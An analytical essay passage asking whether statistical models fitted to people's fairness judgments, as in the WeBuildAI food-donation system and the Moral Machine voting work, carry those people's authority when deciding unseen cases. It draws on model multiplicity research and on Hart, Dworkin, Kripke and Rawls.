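# Whether a model fitted to people's fairness judgments carries their authority when it decides cases they never saw

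## How does a system trained on people's fairness judgments decide for them, and what authority is claimed for it?

Virtual democracy is a way of automating group decisions. The members of a group judge a set of sample cases, and designers fit a statistical model to each member's answers. When a new case comes up, a computer predicts how each member would rank the options and combines the predictions with a voting rule, so the members do not have to vote again. Researchers have tried this method, or similar ones, on decisions such as which charity should receive a load of surplus bread and which patients should take priority in a kidney exchange.

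The fairness questions these systems decide have no agreed answer. Sending food to a poorer neighbourhood may mean a longer drive for a volunteer, and no measurement settles how much extra driving is justified. If developers or officials make this trade-off alone, the people who live with the result may reject it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Boston, where the community pushed back against software for scheduling school start times, although its makers had tried to reduce racial disparities, and the software was never used. Designers who fit models to the judgments of the people affected hope to let those people make the trade-off themselves. But the people judge only sample cases, and it is not obvious in what sense, if any, the model's later decisions are theirs.

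### The general procedure

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out the procedure for a grim example, a driverless car whose brakes have failed and which can only choose whom to hit. Moral philosophers have no agreed rule for this, so they proposed to rely on people's opinions. Their version has four steps:

1. Each participant compares pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs. A list of features (the number of victims, their age, their health and so on) describes each outcome.
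2. A program uses the comparisons to learn a model of each participant's preferences. The model covers every outcome that the features can describe, including outcomes that nobody has compared.
3. The program merges the individual models into a single model of the group's preferences.
4. When a real dilemma arises, the system uses the merged model to work out how the group would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule.

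The second step produces a fitted model, a mathematical function whose parameters a program sets to reproduce a person's recorded answers as closely as possible. Designers want such models to decide unseen cases, meaning cases the person never judged. These may closely resemble the judged cases or differ from them in kind.

Noothigattu and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a website where 1,303,778 people had made 18,254,285 comparisons, about fourteen each. The site's original purpose was to study how people think about such dilemmas, and the idea of also using the answers to automate decisions came later. Even so, Noothigattu and colleagues describe the outcome their system picks as the one that society views as least catastrophic, where "society" means the voters who supplied the comparisons.

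The individual models are merged for speed, because a car cannot poll 1.3 million models in a split second. After the merger, the system no longer consults anyone's individual model, and the choice of voting rule hardly matters. For two standard families of preference model, the option with the highest typical utility provably wins, or ties for the win, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for rising in someone's ranking.

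Kahng, Lee and colleagues call the approach "virtual democracy" in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), but they do not merge the voters' models. They were working with a food charity that had only a small number of voters and could wait a few seconds for an answer, so their system predicts each voter's ranking separately for each new case. This makes their system the better test of whether a model can stand in for a person, because every output can be traced to the models of named voters.

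### A food charity and its 23 voters

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. An employee called a dispatcher chooses the recipient for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh a recipient's need against the volunteer's driving distance. Lee and colleagues spent a year building an algorithm with the people involved.

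The charity emailed its contact list to recruit participants. The researchers answered replies in the order they came and capped each group at five to eight people. The 23 participants were 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers, 6 people from donor organisations, and all 3 of the staff who oversee matching. (One of the six volunteers was a couple who answered together, so the 23 models reflect the judgments of 24 people.) All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in an optional survey had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues defend letting participants select themselves, arguing that elections and public forums do the same. They also concede that the method reproduced the make-up of Pittsburgh's volunteers and nonprofit staff, and they planned to recruit minority participants deliberately in the next round.

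The people who eat the food took no part because, according to Lee and colleagues, pantry clients generally do not know where the food comes from and have no experience of the rescue process, and the charity, for privacy reasons, held no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations were meant to represent them. Kahng (2021), one of the designers, lists this gap among the study's limitations in a doctoral thesis, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*. The gap is large for a system that is said to let stakeholders decide, because the clients have more at stake in the allocation than the donors, who had six models.

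Participants could judge only on the features in front of them, and there were eight:

- travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median household income there
- the poverty rate there
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
- whether the donated food was of a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

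The list of factors came from an earlier study of the charity's stakeholders by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo. The WeBuildAI researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. They left out the recipient's address and type (shelter, pantry and so on) because these might hint at the clients' race, age or gender and bring prejudice into the answers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the researchers had settled part of the fairness question before any participant answered.

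### From answers to a model

In the first session, which lasted an hour, a web application showed each participant two made-up recipients with randomly generated features and asked which should get the donation. Each person answered 40 to 50 such questions while thinking aloud. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 to retrain their models. (Kahng and colleagues speak of roughly 100 comparisons per voter, which fits the people who stayed with the project better than those who left early.)

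The program then assumes that a participant $i$ assigns every possible recipient a utility, and that this utility is a weighted sum of the recipient's features plus some random noise:

$$U_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\beta_i$ is the participant's list of weights, and $\varepsilon$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues take "utility" to mean how much good the participant thinks the allocation would do, for instance to society, rather than the participant's own gain. The model is therefore meant to capture a judgment about what should happen to other people. The noise term is included because people may answer the same question differently on different days.

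In an example with invented numbers and only three of the factors, a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time, 1.5 for poverty and 1 for weeks since the last donation, with each factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry has values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three factors, and a more distant shelter has 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The pantry's utility before noise is −0.4 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the shelter's is −1.2 + 1.35 + 0.8 = 0.95. If the noise on each option has a variance of one half, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' version of the model, the probability that the volunteer picks the shelter is the standard normal distribution function at the difference, $\Phi(0.40)$, or about 66%. To fit the model, the program starts from the choices the volunteer made and adjusts the weights until those choices are as probable as possible. It can then score any recipient, and it ranks a list by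 score with the noise left out.

Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and nonlinear utility functions. With so few answers available, the linear model predicted held-out answers best, and it was the easiest to explain.

In a second session, participants could build a model by hand. They wrote a scoring rule that set how many points to give for a high poverty rate, a short drive and other factors, then tried it on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. In the third session, participants evaluated the two models. They first answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The researcher revealed which model was which only after the participant had picked the one that better represented their thinking.

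Ten people picked the learned model and five picked their own rules. Most chose by how closely the model matched their beliefs. One participant from a recipient organisation instead chose his rules, even though they agreed with 76% of his fresh answers and the learned model agreed with 90%. He thought policy should follow from stated principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. A staff member found that her two models had different priorities. When she wrote rules, she favoured poverty and income, but when she compared pairs, she thought of daily operations and favoured travel time. She chose the learned model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, although she liked how the other pushed her beyond her operational habits. Lee and colleagues had not expected the method of asking to affect the answers in this way. Her case is hard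 to reconcile with the idea that the model copies a view the person already held, because she had two candidates for that view and had to choose between them.

### From models to a decision

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With $m$ recipients, the one a model ranks first gets $m - 1$ points, the second gets $m - 2$, and so on down to zero for the last. The system then orders the recipients by their total points. The designers describe the models as voting, which is a convenient shorthand for this arithmetic.

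For example, three models might each rank three recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A staff member's model ranks the pantry first, the shelter second and an after-school programme third. The model of someone from a recipient organisation ranks them shelter, pantry, programme, and a volunteer's ranks them shelter, programme, pantry. The shelter wins with 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, ahead of the pantry with 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the programme with 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The designers chose this rule because it is simple and because, as Kahng and colleagues prove, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far apart.

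The votes of the 23 models carried different weights. Lee and colleagues asked participants how much influence each group should have, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. Of 15 people, 13 gave the charity's staff the largest share, reasoning that staff run the operation and know all of it. Fourteen, some of them donors, put donors last or tied for last, reasoning that a donor's involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The average shares were 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors, and the researchers split each group's share evenly among its members.

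In the three-voter example, the staff model would have a weight of about 15 and the other two about 3 each. The pantry would then get 2 × 15 + 1 × 3 = 33 points and the shelter 15 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 27, so the pantry would win. In the actual system, one staff member's model outweighs the models of all six donors combined.

Only 15 of the 23 participants completed all the sessions and chose between their two models. The other eight dropped out after the first session or two, when their schedules or jobs changed. Yet the algorithm that Lee and colleagues evaluated contained all 23 models, so it counted votes from eight models whose owners had not made that choice. Because the votes were weighted, the table below combines the attendance record with the voting weights; the last column is simple division.

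| Group | Models in the algorithm | Owners who chose between their two models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 5 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 5 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 2 | 11% | 1.8% |

The eight models together held about 19.5% of the vote, but they included four of the donors' six models. Most of what the system counted as the donors' opinion therefore came from models that those donors had never compared with an alternative.

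In the fourth session, participants saw the result, a screen that lists the twelve highest-ranked recipients for a donation, with each one's Borda score and average rank within each stakeholder group. A human dispatcher makes the final choice from the list, and almost all participants were glad of that. One reason was that a dispatcher may know things the eight factors leave out (one staff member's example was a recipient who loves peaches and makes pies with them). One volunteer trusted the algorithm but still wanted a person to oversee it, because she had worked hard on her own model and could not tell whether the others had been as careful.

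Kahng and colleagues aimed for an algorithm that would "automatically make the decisions" the charity most often faces, while Lee and colleagues built and tested a tool that recommends recipients to a dispatcher. If the dispatcher uses her own judgment to pick from a list of twelve, the decision is at least partly hers, and the charity's ordinary authority over its own operations covers it. It is harder to say what authority covers the things the models determine without her, including the order of the list and the exclusion of every recipient ranked below twelfth.

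### The result on past donations, and what became of the system

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018. For each donation, they removed the recipients that were closed or could not take that kind of food, used the 23 models to rank the rest, and compared the outcome with what the dispatchers had done.

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did. Lee and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means one organisation receives them all. The dispatchers' allocations scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 5% of the total under the dispatchers and about 20% under the algorithm. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas (the median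 poverty rate was 21.6%, against 18.3% for the dispatchers), and the median distance fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

These results are good, though they come only from a simulation. They aren't evidence of authority, because the Gini index measures how equal a distribution is, regardless of who chose it. Lee and colleagues also ran a program that picked an eligible recipient at random. It scored 32, which is more equal than either the dispatchers or the participants' models, but that doesn't give it a better claim to represent the charity's stakeholders.

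The researchers planned to deploy the system next, but the charity's dispatchers now seem to use a different tool. According to *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, published by Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue runs on, research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of WeBuildAI, led to a tool named Suggested Nonprofits. It screens out recipients that are closed or cannot take the food and ranks the others, moving up those that are close to the donor or have waited long for a donation. The account mentions no models of individual participants and no vote. The tool also does not use data on food insecurity, because that data is patchy across the regions the platform serves, whereas the participants' models gave weight to poverty, income and access to food. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, one of the platform's directors, reports that the sites in the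 lowest quarter for rescues received have doubled the number they receive since the tool's launch, and she insists that the technology is there to support dispatchers' local knowledge. As recently as spring 2026, Procaccia (2026), who helped design the voting system, presented it in a lecture as a decision-support tool with results on historical data. None of these accounts describes the 23 models voting on live donations, so the question of authority in this case concerns decisions that the system was built to make but, as far as the public record shows, has not made.

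### The inheritance claim

Kahng and colleagues would ideally consult the voters on every decision. Since that would defeat the purpose of automation, they use the models "as a proxy for the flesh and blood voters". Lee and colleagues likewise write that the models vote on people's behalf, and they class this as direct participatory governance, in which citizens' input goes straight into policy. The idea also has supporters outside allocation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* envisions AI that extrapolates a citizen's political preferences and advocates on the citizen's behalf.

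This language rests on what can be called the inheritance claim, which is that a fitted model's decisions on unseen cases carry the authority of the people whose judgments the designers used to fit it. None of these designers states the claim so directly, and some might say only that the system allocates food well or that people prefer it to the alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a position paper by Conitzer and colleagues which suggests that pooling many people's moral views may cancel out individual mistakes. If so, that is a reason to think the system's answers are good, but it would apply even if the participants had been anonymous strangers with no stake in the matter. The words "proxy" and "on their behalf" also imply that the decision is in some sense the participants' own.

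Authority is the standing to settle a question for others, so that they have reason to accept the decision because of who made it or how they made it. It is different from accuracy, and neither guarantees the other. Football players have reason to accept a referee's call even when they believe it is wrong, while a spectator with a better view of the foul has no standing to award the penalty.

Legitimacy is the moral justification for exercising decision-making power, while perceived legitimacy is whether people accept that power. Lee and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber and later work on public participation, call a policy legitimate when its constituents have good reason to support it. Their evidence is mostly about perception. All the participants said the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. Some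 spontaneously described the Borda vote as democratic, a word the researchers had deliberately avoided. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, but she still considered the algorithm fair because a group had built it. A charity can use such findings to judge whether people will accept a system, but they don't establish that its power is justified, because people can accept unjustified power or resist power that is justified.

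There are several ways for a person to stand behind a decision that someone or something else makes. Actual consent is agreement that a person has given by a word or act meant to give it. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person did not give but would have given if asked. Authorisation is an act that gives someone else the right to decide or act in one's name, within some scope. A mandate is authorisation that a group gives collectively through a recognised procedure, such as an election. Ratification is approval that makes a past decision the approver's own. A volunteer who tells the charity to use her model for bread donations until the end of the year gives authorisation. If she reads through last week's allocations and says that she stands by them, she ratifies them. If she would have agreed but nobody asked her, her consent is hypothetical.

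Authority might pass from the participants to the system's decisions in any of four ways. The first is accurate prediction, if giving the answer a person would have given is enough to make the decision theirs. The second is representation, if a model can stand for someone as a delegate or a member of parliament does. The third is prior authorisation, if the participants gave the system the right to decide later cases in their name when they trained or chose their models. The fourth is a democratic procedure, if a group with the standing to govern the matter adopted the system as its way of deciding, so that the outputs bound its members as the result of an ordinary vote would.

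## On a case no participant saw, who supplies the answer?

Authority might pass in any of these four ways, but it still has to reach cases that the participants never judged. The model's answer on such a case depends on the participants' recorded choices and on the modeller's assumptions about which features describe a case, what shape the function has, and how to treat choices that do not fit it.

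Noothigattu and colleagues say they chose a weighted sum of features as a simple way to illustrate their framework, and they note that a more complex function could replace it. In the food charity's model, the weighted sum means that each additional client adds the same amount to a recipient's score, whether it is the tenth client or the thousandth, and that a high poverty rate adds as much to a large pantry's score as to a small one's. Because the model includes a noise term, the fitting procedure treats a choice that goes against the scores as a random slip, even when the participant was following a rule that the formula cannot express.

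### Four kinds of unseen case

Most new cases only combine familiar values in a new way. If each of the charity's eight factors took just three values, there would be 6,561 possible recipients and more than 21 million pairs of them, of which any one participant judged only a tiny fraction. The recorded choices largely determine the answers in these cases because they constrain the weights, and the main assumption is that the factors add up independently. That assumption can fail. Some participants took the type of food into account, so Lee and colleagues fitted two models for each of them, one for common donations and one for less common ones. The models were more accurate overall, even though each had about half the data. The designers could make this change because they had noticed the pattern. If a participant also thought that a long drive was acceptable for a poor neighbourhood but not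 for a rich one, the formula would still treat distance and poverty separately.

Other cases have a value outside the range that people judged. The charity's web application described recipients with up to 1,000 clients a month. If an organisation with 3,000 clients joined, no participant would have judged a recipient that large, and the model's answer would depend on how the fitted function continues beyond the data.

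A case can also depend on a feature that the model lacks. The designers excluded the type of organisation to keep prejudice out of the answers. One of the recipient organisations whose staff took part was an animal shelter. Participants who think that people should eat before animals could not express this in their choices, and the model gives the shelter and a soup kitchen the same score if their eight values match. More comparisons that leave out the type of organisation would not change this.

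A new kind of case is hardest to notice when a familiar feature has changed its meaning. Twelve weeks without a donation normally suggest that the charity has overlooked a recipient. If a pantry has just reopened after three months of repairs, the same gap may mean only that nobody was there to receive food. The model still applies its usual weight because twelve weeks is within the familiar range, but that weight came from participants' judgments about recipients who seemed overlooked.

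### Two models, one set of answers

A small invented example shows how the modeller can decide a case without overriding a single answer. Model A scores a recipient by doubling its poverty value and adding its size, with both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Model B does the same but stops counting size above 0.5:

$$A = 2 \times \text{poverty} + \text{size}, \qquad B = 2 \times \text{poverty} + \min(\text{size},\ 0.5)$$

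On the charity's scale, a size of 0.5 would be 500 clients a month. Suppose a participant has judged only recipients of that size or smaller. The two models then give identical scores in every comparison the participant made, so they match the recorded choices equally well. Now a donation comes in that either of two recipients can take.

| Recipient | Poverty | Size | Score under A | Score under B |
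|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Under model A, the food goes to X, and under model B, it goes to Y. The participant's answers give no reason to prefer either model, so the modeller chose between them, perhaps by accepting the software's default function shape. If X gets the food, the people at Y go without it because of that choice.

Asking about large recipients can help distinguish such models, and the charity's designers did ask, since the program drew sizes from the whole range. But noisy answers make this slow. With the noise used in the earlier worked example, a person whose views match model A would pick X about 54% of the time, and a person whose views match model B about 34%. On average, it would take nearly 40 answers to this one comparison, almost a whole session's worth, before the evidence favoured the right model by twenty to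 one, and that would test only one property of one factor.

The charity's designers ran into this problem in real data. Several participants gave their highest scores to medium-sized organisations and lower ones to both small and large. A straight line cannot reproduce that pattern, because its scores can only rise with size, fall with it or stay the same. So Lee and colleagues tried adding squared terms, which let the curve rise and then fall. The curved models captured the shapes of the participants' preferences better but predicted their choices slightly worse, probably because there were more parameters to estimate from the same few answers. Each higher power they added, up to the fourth, lowered the accuracy further, and the designers kept the straight line.

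Fitting a straight line was a sensible way to predict choices from little data. But for participants who favoured medium-sized organisations, it meant that the model's treatment of very large ones came from a statistical trade-off they had no part in. Of the five participants who preferred the rules they had written to their learned models, four did so because their rules weighed the important factors better and screened out the unimportant ones. The learned models contained rules these participants disagreed with, and Lee and colleagues give the example of a weight that rises steadily with the size of the organisation. Some of those who chose the learned model preferred its even gradations to the steps in their own rules, and they had seen and accepted the straight line.

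Many people's reasoning about allocation in other settings does not fit a straight line well. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, for instance by counting a feature only once it passed a certain level. Model B is a rule of this type. The sample was small and the domain different, so the proportion may not carry over to food donations, but the interviews make it hard to regard B as a contrived alternative to A.

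### Models that fit equally well

Statisticians have long known that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In current work, a Rashomon set contains every model, within some chosen class, whose error is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a good reference model $f_0$:

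$$\mathcal{R} = \{ f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_0) + \epsilon \}$$

Models in the set can still disagree about an individual case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The size of the set also depends on the tolerance, which the data do not determine. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application.

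A closely related problem is underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use. They trained models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point between runs. The models performed alike on the standard test but differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Such a test therefore gives little evidence of how a model will handle cases outside the range people judged or in a changed situation.

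Research from 2026 treats disagreement between equally accurate models as ordinary. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) lists choices that can each produce conflicting predictions: the dataset, the features, the class of model and the training settings. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) finds the same in forecasting, where equally accurate models give different future trajectories. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that noisy data make such disagreement common, and that a model picked at random from a set of equally accurate models may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one available. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that conflicts are especially frequent near the boundary between two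 decisions and disproportionately affect members of minority groups.

That last paper also borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" from Black and colleagues (2022). If one model refuses someone a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used the first. A food pantry that loses a donation under model A could ask the same question. Saying that the participants wanted this outcome would not answer it, because their choices support model B equally well. The pantry is in one respect worse off than a defendant whom a court has scored for risk. Whether the defendant reoffends may later become known and show which model was wrong, but no later event can show which pantry deserved the donation. The only way to check the model is therefore to ask the participants, which the system is designed to avoid.

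Good average performance can also hide large mistakes on particular cases. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who had to choose between options even when they felt torn or indifferent. When that happened, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their single most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. A standard learning program that did not account for this behaviour then estimated each person's weights and used them to pick one of five candidates. The picks lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake on average, and between 17% and 39% in the worst case. These are stylised simulations with only five features and a known right answer, but forced choices between two options are the usual way of collecting such data.

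The participants' choices can still settle an unseen case. If every model that fits those choices well would send the bread to the same shelter, the choices settle the case as firmly as data can, and it hardly matters which of the models the designer used. This will often be so for new combinations of familiar values. But the agreement only counts if the set of models is wide enough. A thousand models that all leave out the type of organisation will agree about the animal shelter and the soup kitchen because none of them includes the feature that distinguishes the two.

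### Do past answers commit a person to a rule?

A defender of the inheritance claim can reply that people are often committed to more than they have considered. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems she has never seen. Likewise, a volunteer who has put poor neighbourhoods first in forty cases seems committed to doing so in the forty-first, and if she refused without giving a reason, the others could accuse her of inconsistency. On this view, the modeller only works out what the participants' own principle implies.

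It is hard to say which principle that is. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares two ways of teaching a boy how to behave in church. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. Another takes off his own hat and tells the boy to do the same. The boy who learns from the example has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he does it, and whether he puts the hat under the seat. A program that learns from forty choices faces the same problem, but it can't ask which details matter, as the boy can ask his father.

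Even a rule in words leaves some cases open. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. He calls this the open texture of rules and attributes it to rule-makers' inability to foresee every combination of facts. Because they have not thought about the toy car, they have not decided what they want in that case. Whoever decides it has to make a new choice, weighing the quiet of the park against the pleasure of the children. On Hart's account, a participant who preferred a pantry with 400 clients to one with 200 may have had no aim concerning an organisation with 3,000.

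Ronald Dworkin rejected the view that judges make new choices wherever the rules don't settle a case, and his alternative gives the defender a much stronger argument. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argues that a judge with a novel case should look for the principles that fit past decisions well enough and best justify them as a matter of political morality, then apply those principles to the new case. The judge's answer can count as what the past decisions already required, even though no earlier judge had considered the question. If a fitted model did the same for a participant's choices, there would be good reason to treat its answers as hers.

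But fitting a model is only half of Dworkin's method. Models A and B fit the record equally well, so his judge would next ask why size should count. If it counts because more people get to eat, additional clients always strengthen a recipient's claim, which favours A. If it counts because a larger organisation can hand out the food before it spoils, size stops mattering once the organisation is large enough. The charity's unit of donation is a carload of about 60 meals, which a pantry with 500 clients can presumably distribute as easily as one with 1,000, so this reason favours B. In the earlier interviews from which the designers drew their list of factors, stakeholders had mentioned both how fast a recipient could distribute food and how many people it served.

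Minimising prediction error does not answer this question. Participants thought aloud while they made their comparisons, so some of their reasons were recorded, but the fitting procedure used only their choices. A modeller could study the recordings, decide which reason made the best sense of the choices and pick the function accordingly. That might well produce better decisions. But it would also be an act of interpretation, and the modeller, unlike a judge, holds no office, has no duty to publish reasons and is not subject to a court of appeal.

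Saul Kripke describes a more radical version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her past makes it true that she meant addition. Like the two rules, model A and model B agree on every past case but differ on the next.

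We should not rest much on the sceptic's conclusion, because if past use never fixed a rule, promises, statutes and recipes would be as indeterminate as fitted models. In practice we easily tell addition from quaddition, because people learned to add from others who corrected them, can explain what they are doing, and would object to the answer 5. The narrower lesson for virtual democracy is that a list of past answers does not identify a rule by itself, and a dataset of pairwise choices leaves out most of what normally helps to identify it. Common sense also cannot rule out the rival rule here, as it does quaddition, because a cap on the credit for size is a normal thing to believe in.

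### Is the best-fitting curve a principle the person holds?

People can hold principles they cannot state. Native speakers of English follow grammatical rules that few of them could write down, and John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compares the study of our sense of justice to the study of grammar. A curve that matches a volunteer's choices might describe such a tacit principle, even if she has never thought in terms of weights and sums.

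But Rawls's own method requires more than a match. He begins with considered judgments, those made in conditions where a person's sense of justice is likely to work well, and sets aside judgments made hesitantly or influenced by fear or self-interest. He then looks for principles that account for the rest. When a principle and a judgment conflict, a person may change the principle or give up the judgment, and she goes back and forth until they cohere. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

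Lee and colleagues name reflective equilibrium as a goal, and their sessions left room for it. One volunteer at first sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then used a new set of comparisons to check whether this view held up in different situations. Fitting alone never leads anyone to withdraw an answer, because the program only adjusts the weights to suit the answers it is given. A model fitted to the volunteer's first choices would have averaged over an inconsistency that the volunteer, on reflection, wanted to remove. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed also changed their opinions during the conversation.

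The fitting step also treats hesitant judgments the same as considered ones. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of those kidney interviews, each containing three spoken comparisons, for signs of indecision such as back-and-forth reasoning or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. One participant, torn between a patient with a dependent and a patient who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced choice records that answer in the same form as a confident one. Flanigan and Si object that this misrepresents the answer's authority by treating a choice made under conflict as a full endorsement, and Rawls would have excluded such a judgment, at least at the start.

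Their main result goes further, because it concerns a person who holds a clear principle and answers without confusion. Suppose there are two donations and two recipients, one of whom is the participant's relative. The participant cares mostly that each recipient gets something (a weight of 0.9) and slightly about helping the relative (a weight of 0.1). Giving one donation to each is therefore worth 0.95, and giving both to the relative is worth 0.10. Now a researcher asks about a single donation. The wish for an even split gives no guidance, because it favours whichever recipient misses out on the other donation, which the researcher has not mentioned. Only the small preference for the relative can decide the answer, so the participant chooses the relative, and does the same when asked about the other donation. A model that assumes each case is independent of the rest will fit these answers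 perfectly and give both donations to the relative.

More data would not correct the error. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of pairwise answers can reveal how much a priority matters to a person if it balances out in this way across every question. They show that this can happen with several ordinary ideas of fairness, including equal treatment of comparable people and giving each group its proper share. The proof assumes that the person gives equal weight to everything that might happen in the other cases, which real people may not do. A volunteer at the charity, for example, might answer with the dispatchers' lopsided record in mind. Her choices would then give some evidence of her egalitarian views, but that evidence would depend on a pattern of allocation that the new system was supposed to end.

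The charity's model partly avoids this problem. Two of its eight factors, the weeks since the last donation and the number of donations in three months, bring a recipient's history into each comparison, so participants could favour whoever had missed out. They had no way to say that a neighbourhood or a type of organisation should receive a certain share overall. Whether such a principle could influence the model again depended on the features the designers had provided.

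Flanigan and Si's example also counts against the comparison with grammar. A curve can reproduce everything a person said and still be the opposite of what she believes, so a close match doesn't show that she holds the principle, even tacitly. To hold a principle, a person must at least be ready to use it as a reason and to treat departures from it as mistakes. The volunteers and staff who saw their learned models and disagreed with the weight given to size were not ready to do either.

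The participant who put principles before his own case-by-case answers was a shelter and food pantry director whom Lee and colleagues label R2. The learned model matched 45 (90%) of his 50 fresh answers, while his written rule matched only 38 (76%). He still chose the rule, after a researcher had shown him each of the 12 cases where it differed from his own answer.

If the best-fitting curve were the principle that a person holds, R2 would simply be wrong about himself, and the designers should have used the learned model on his behalf. It is more natural to say that he had the standing to decide which of his judgments counted. By choosing the rule, he treated the 12 answers that broke it as lapses, which is a move that reflective equilibrium allows and that curve fitting cannot make for him. The learned model reproduced most of those lapses faithfully. (At least seven of the 12 must have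 been among the 45 answers it matched, since it missed only five in all.)

R2's written rule had limits too. He could use only the factors that the researchers offered, and he could not foresee every recipient it would apply to, so Hart's point about the toy car holds for him as much as for any legislator. But he wrote the rule's steps and caps himself. When the rule yields a clear answer about a recipient he never considered, the defender can fairly say that he is committed to that answer until he revises the rule. The ten participants who examined their learned models and chose them can be committed in a similar way, at least for the kinds of recipient that the graphs and test cases covered. They are committed because they decided to adopt the model, which the eight people who left the study early never did.

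## How often does the model say what the participant would have said?

Of the 15 participants who chose between a learned model and their own written rules, 14 had first answered 50 new comparisons, so the researchers could count how many answers each model matched. Lee and colleagues report that the learned models matched 56% to 94% of a person's answers, with an average of 83%. The written rules matched 68% to 92%, with an average of 78%. The averages in the table come from Lee and colleagues' figures for individuals.

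| Group | People tested | Learned model: average (range) | Written rules: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 2 | 92% (both 92%) | 77% (68–86%) |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% (74–94%) | 78% (70–92%) |
| Donors | 2 | 82% (78–86%) | 68% (both 68%) |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% (56–92%) | 82% (76–88%) |

Guessing would get half the answers right, so 83% is good for a formula fitted to so few choices, but the average model was still wrong about one answer in six. The individual figures are rough, because with 50 questions the margin of error is typically about ten percentage points either way. One volunteer's learned model matched 28 of 50 answers, which is hard to distinguish from chance, while the same volunteer's written rules matched 40. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy was low when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently. The two staff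 models they tested were among the most accurate, which helps the system because the staff have the most votes.

Eight people left early, so the researchers could only train on some of their original answers and test on the rest. The average accuracy was 82%, close to the result for the other participants, but it can't reflect any change of mind after the early sessions.

### Which cases the test covered

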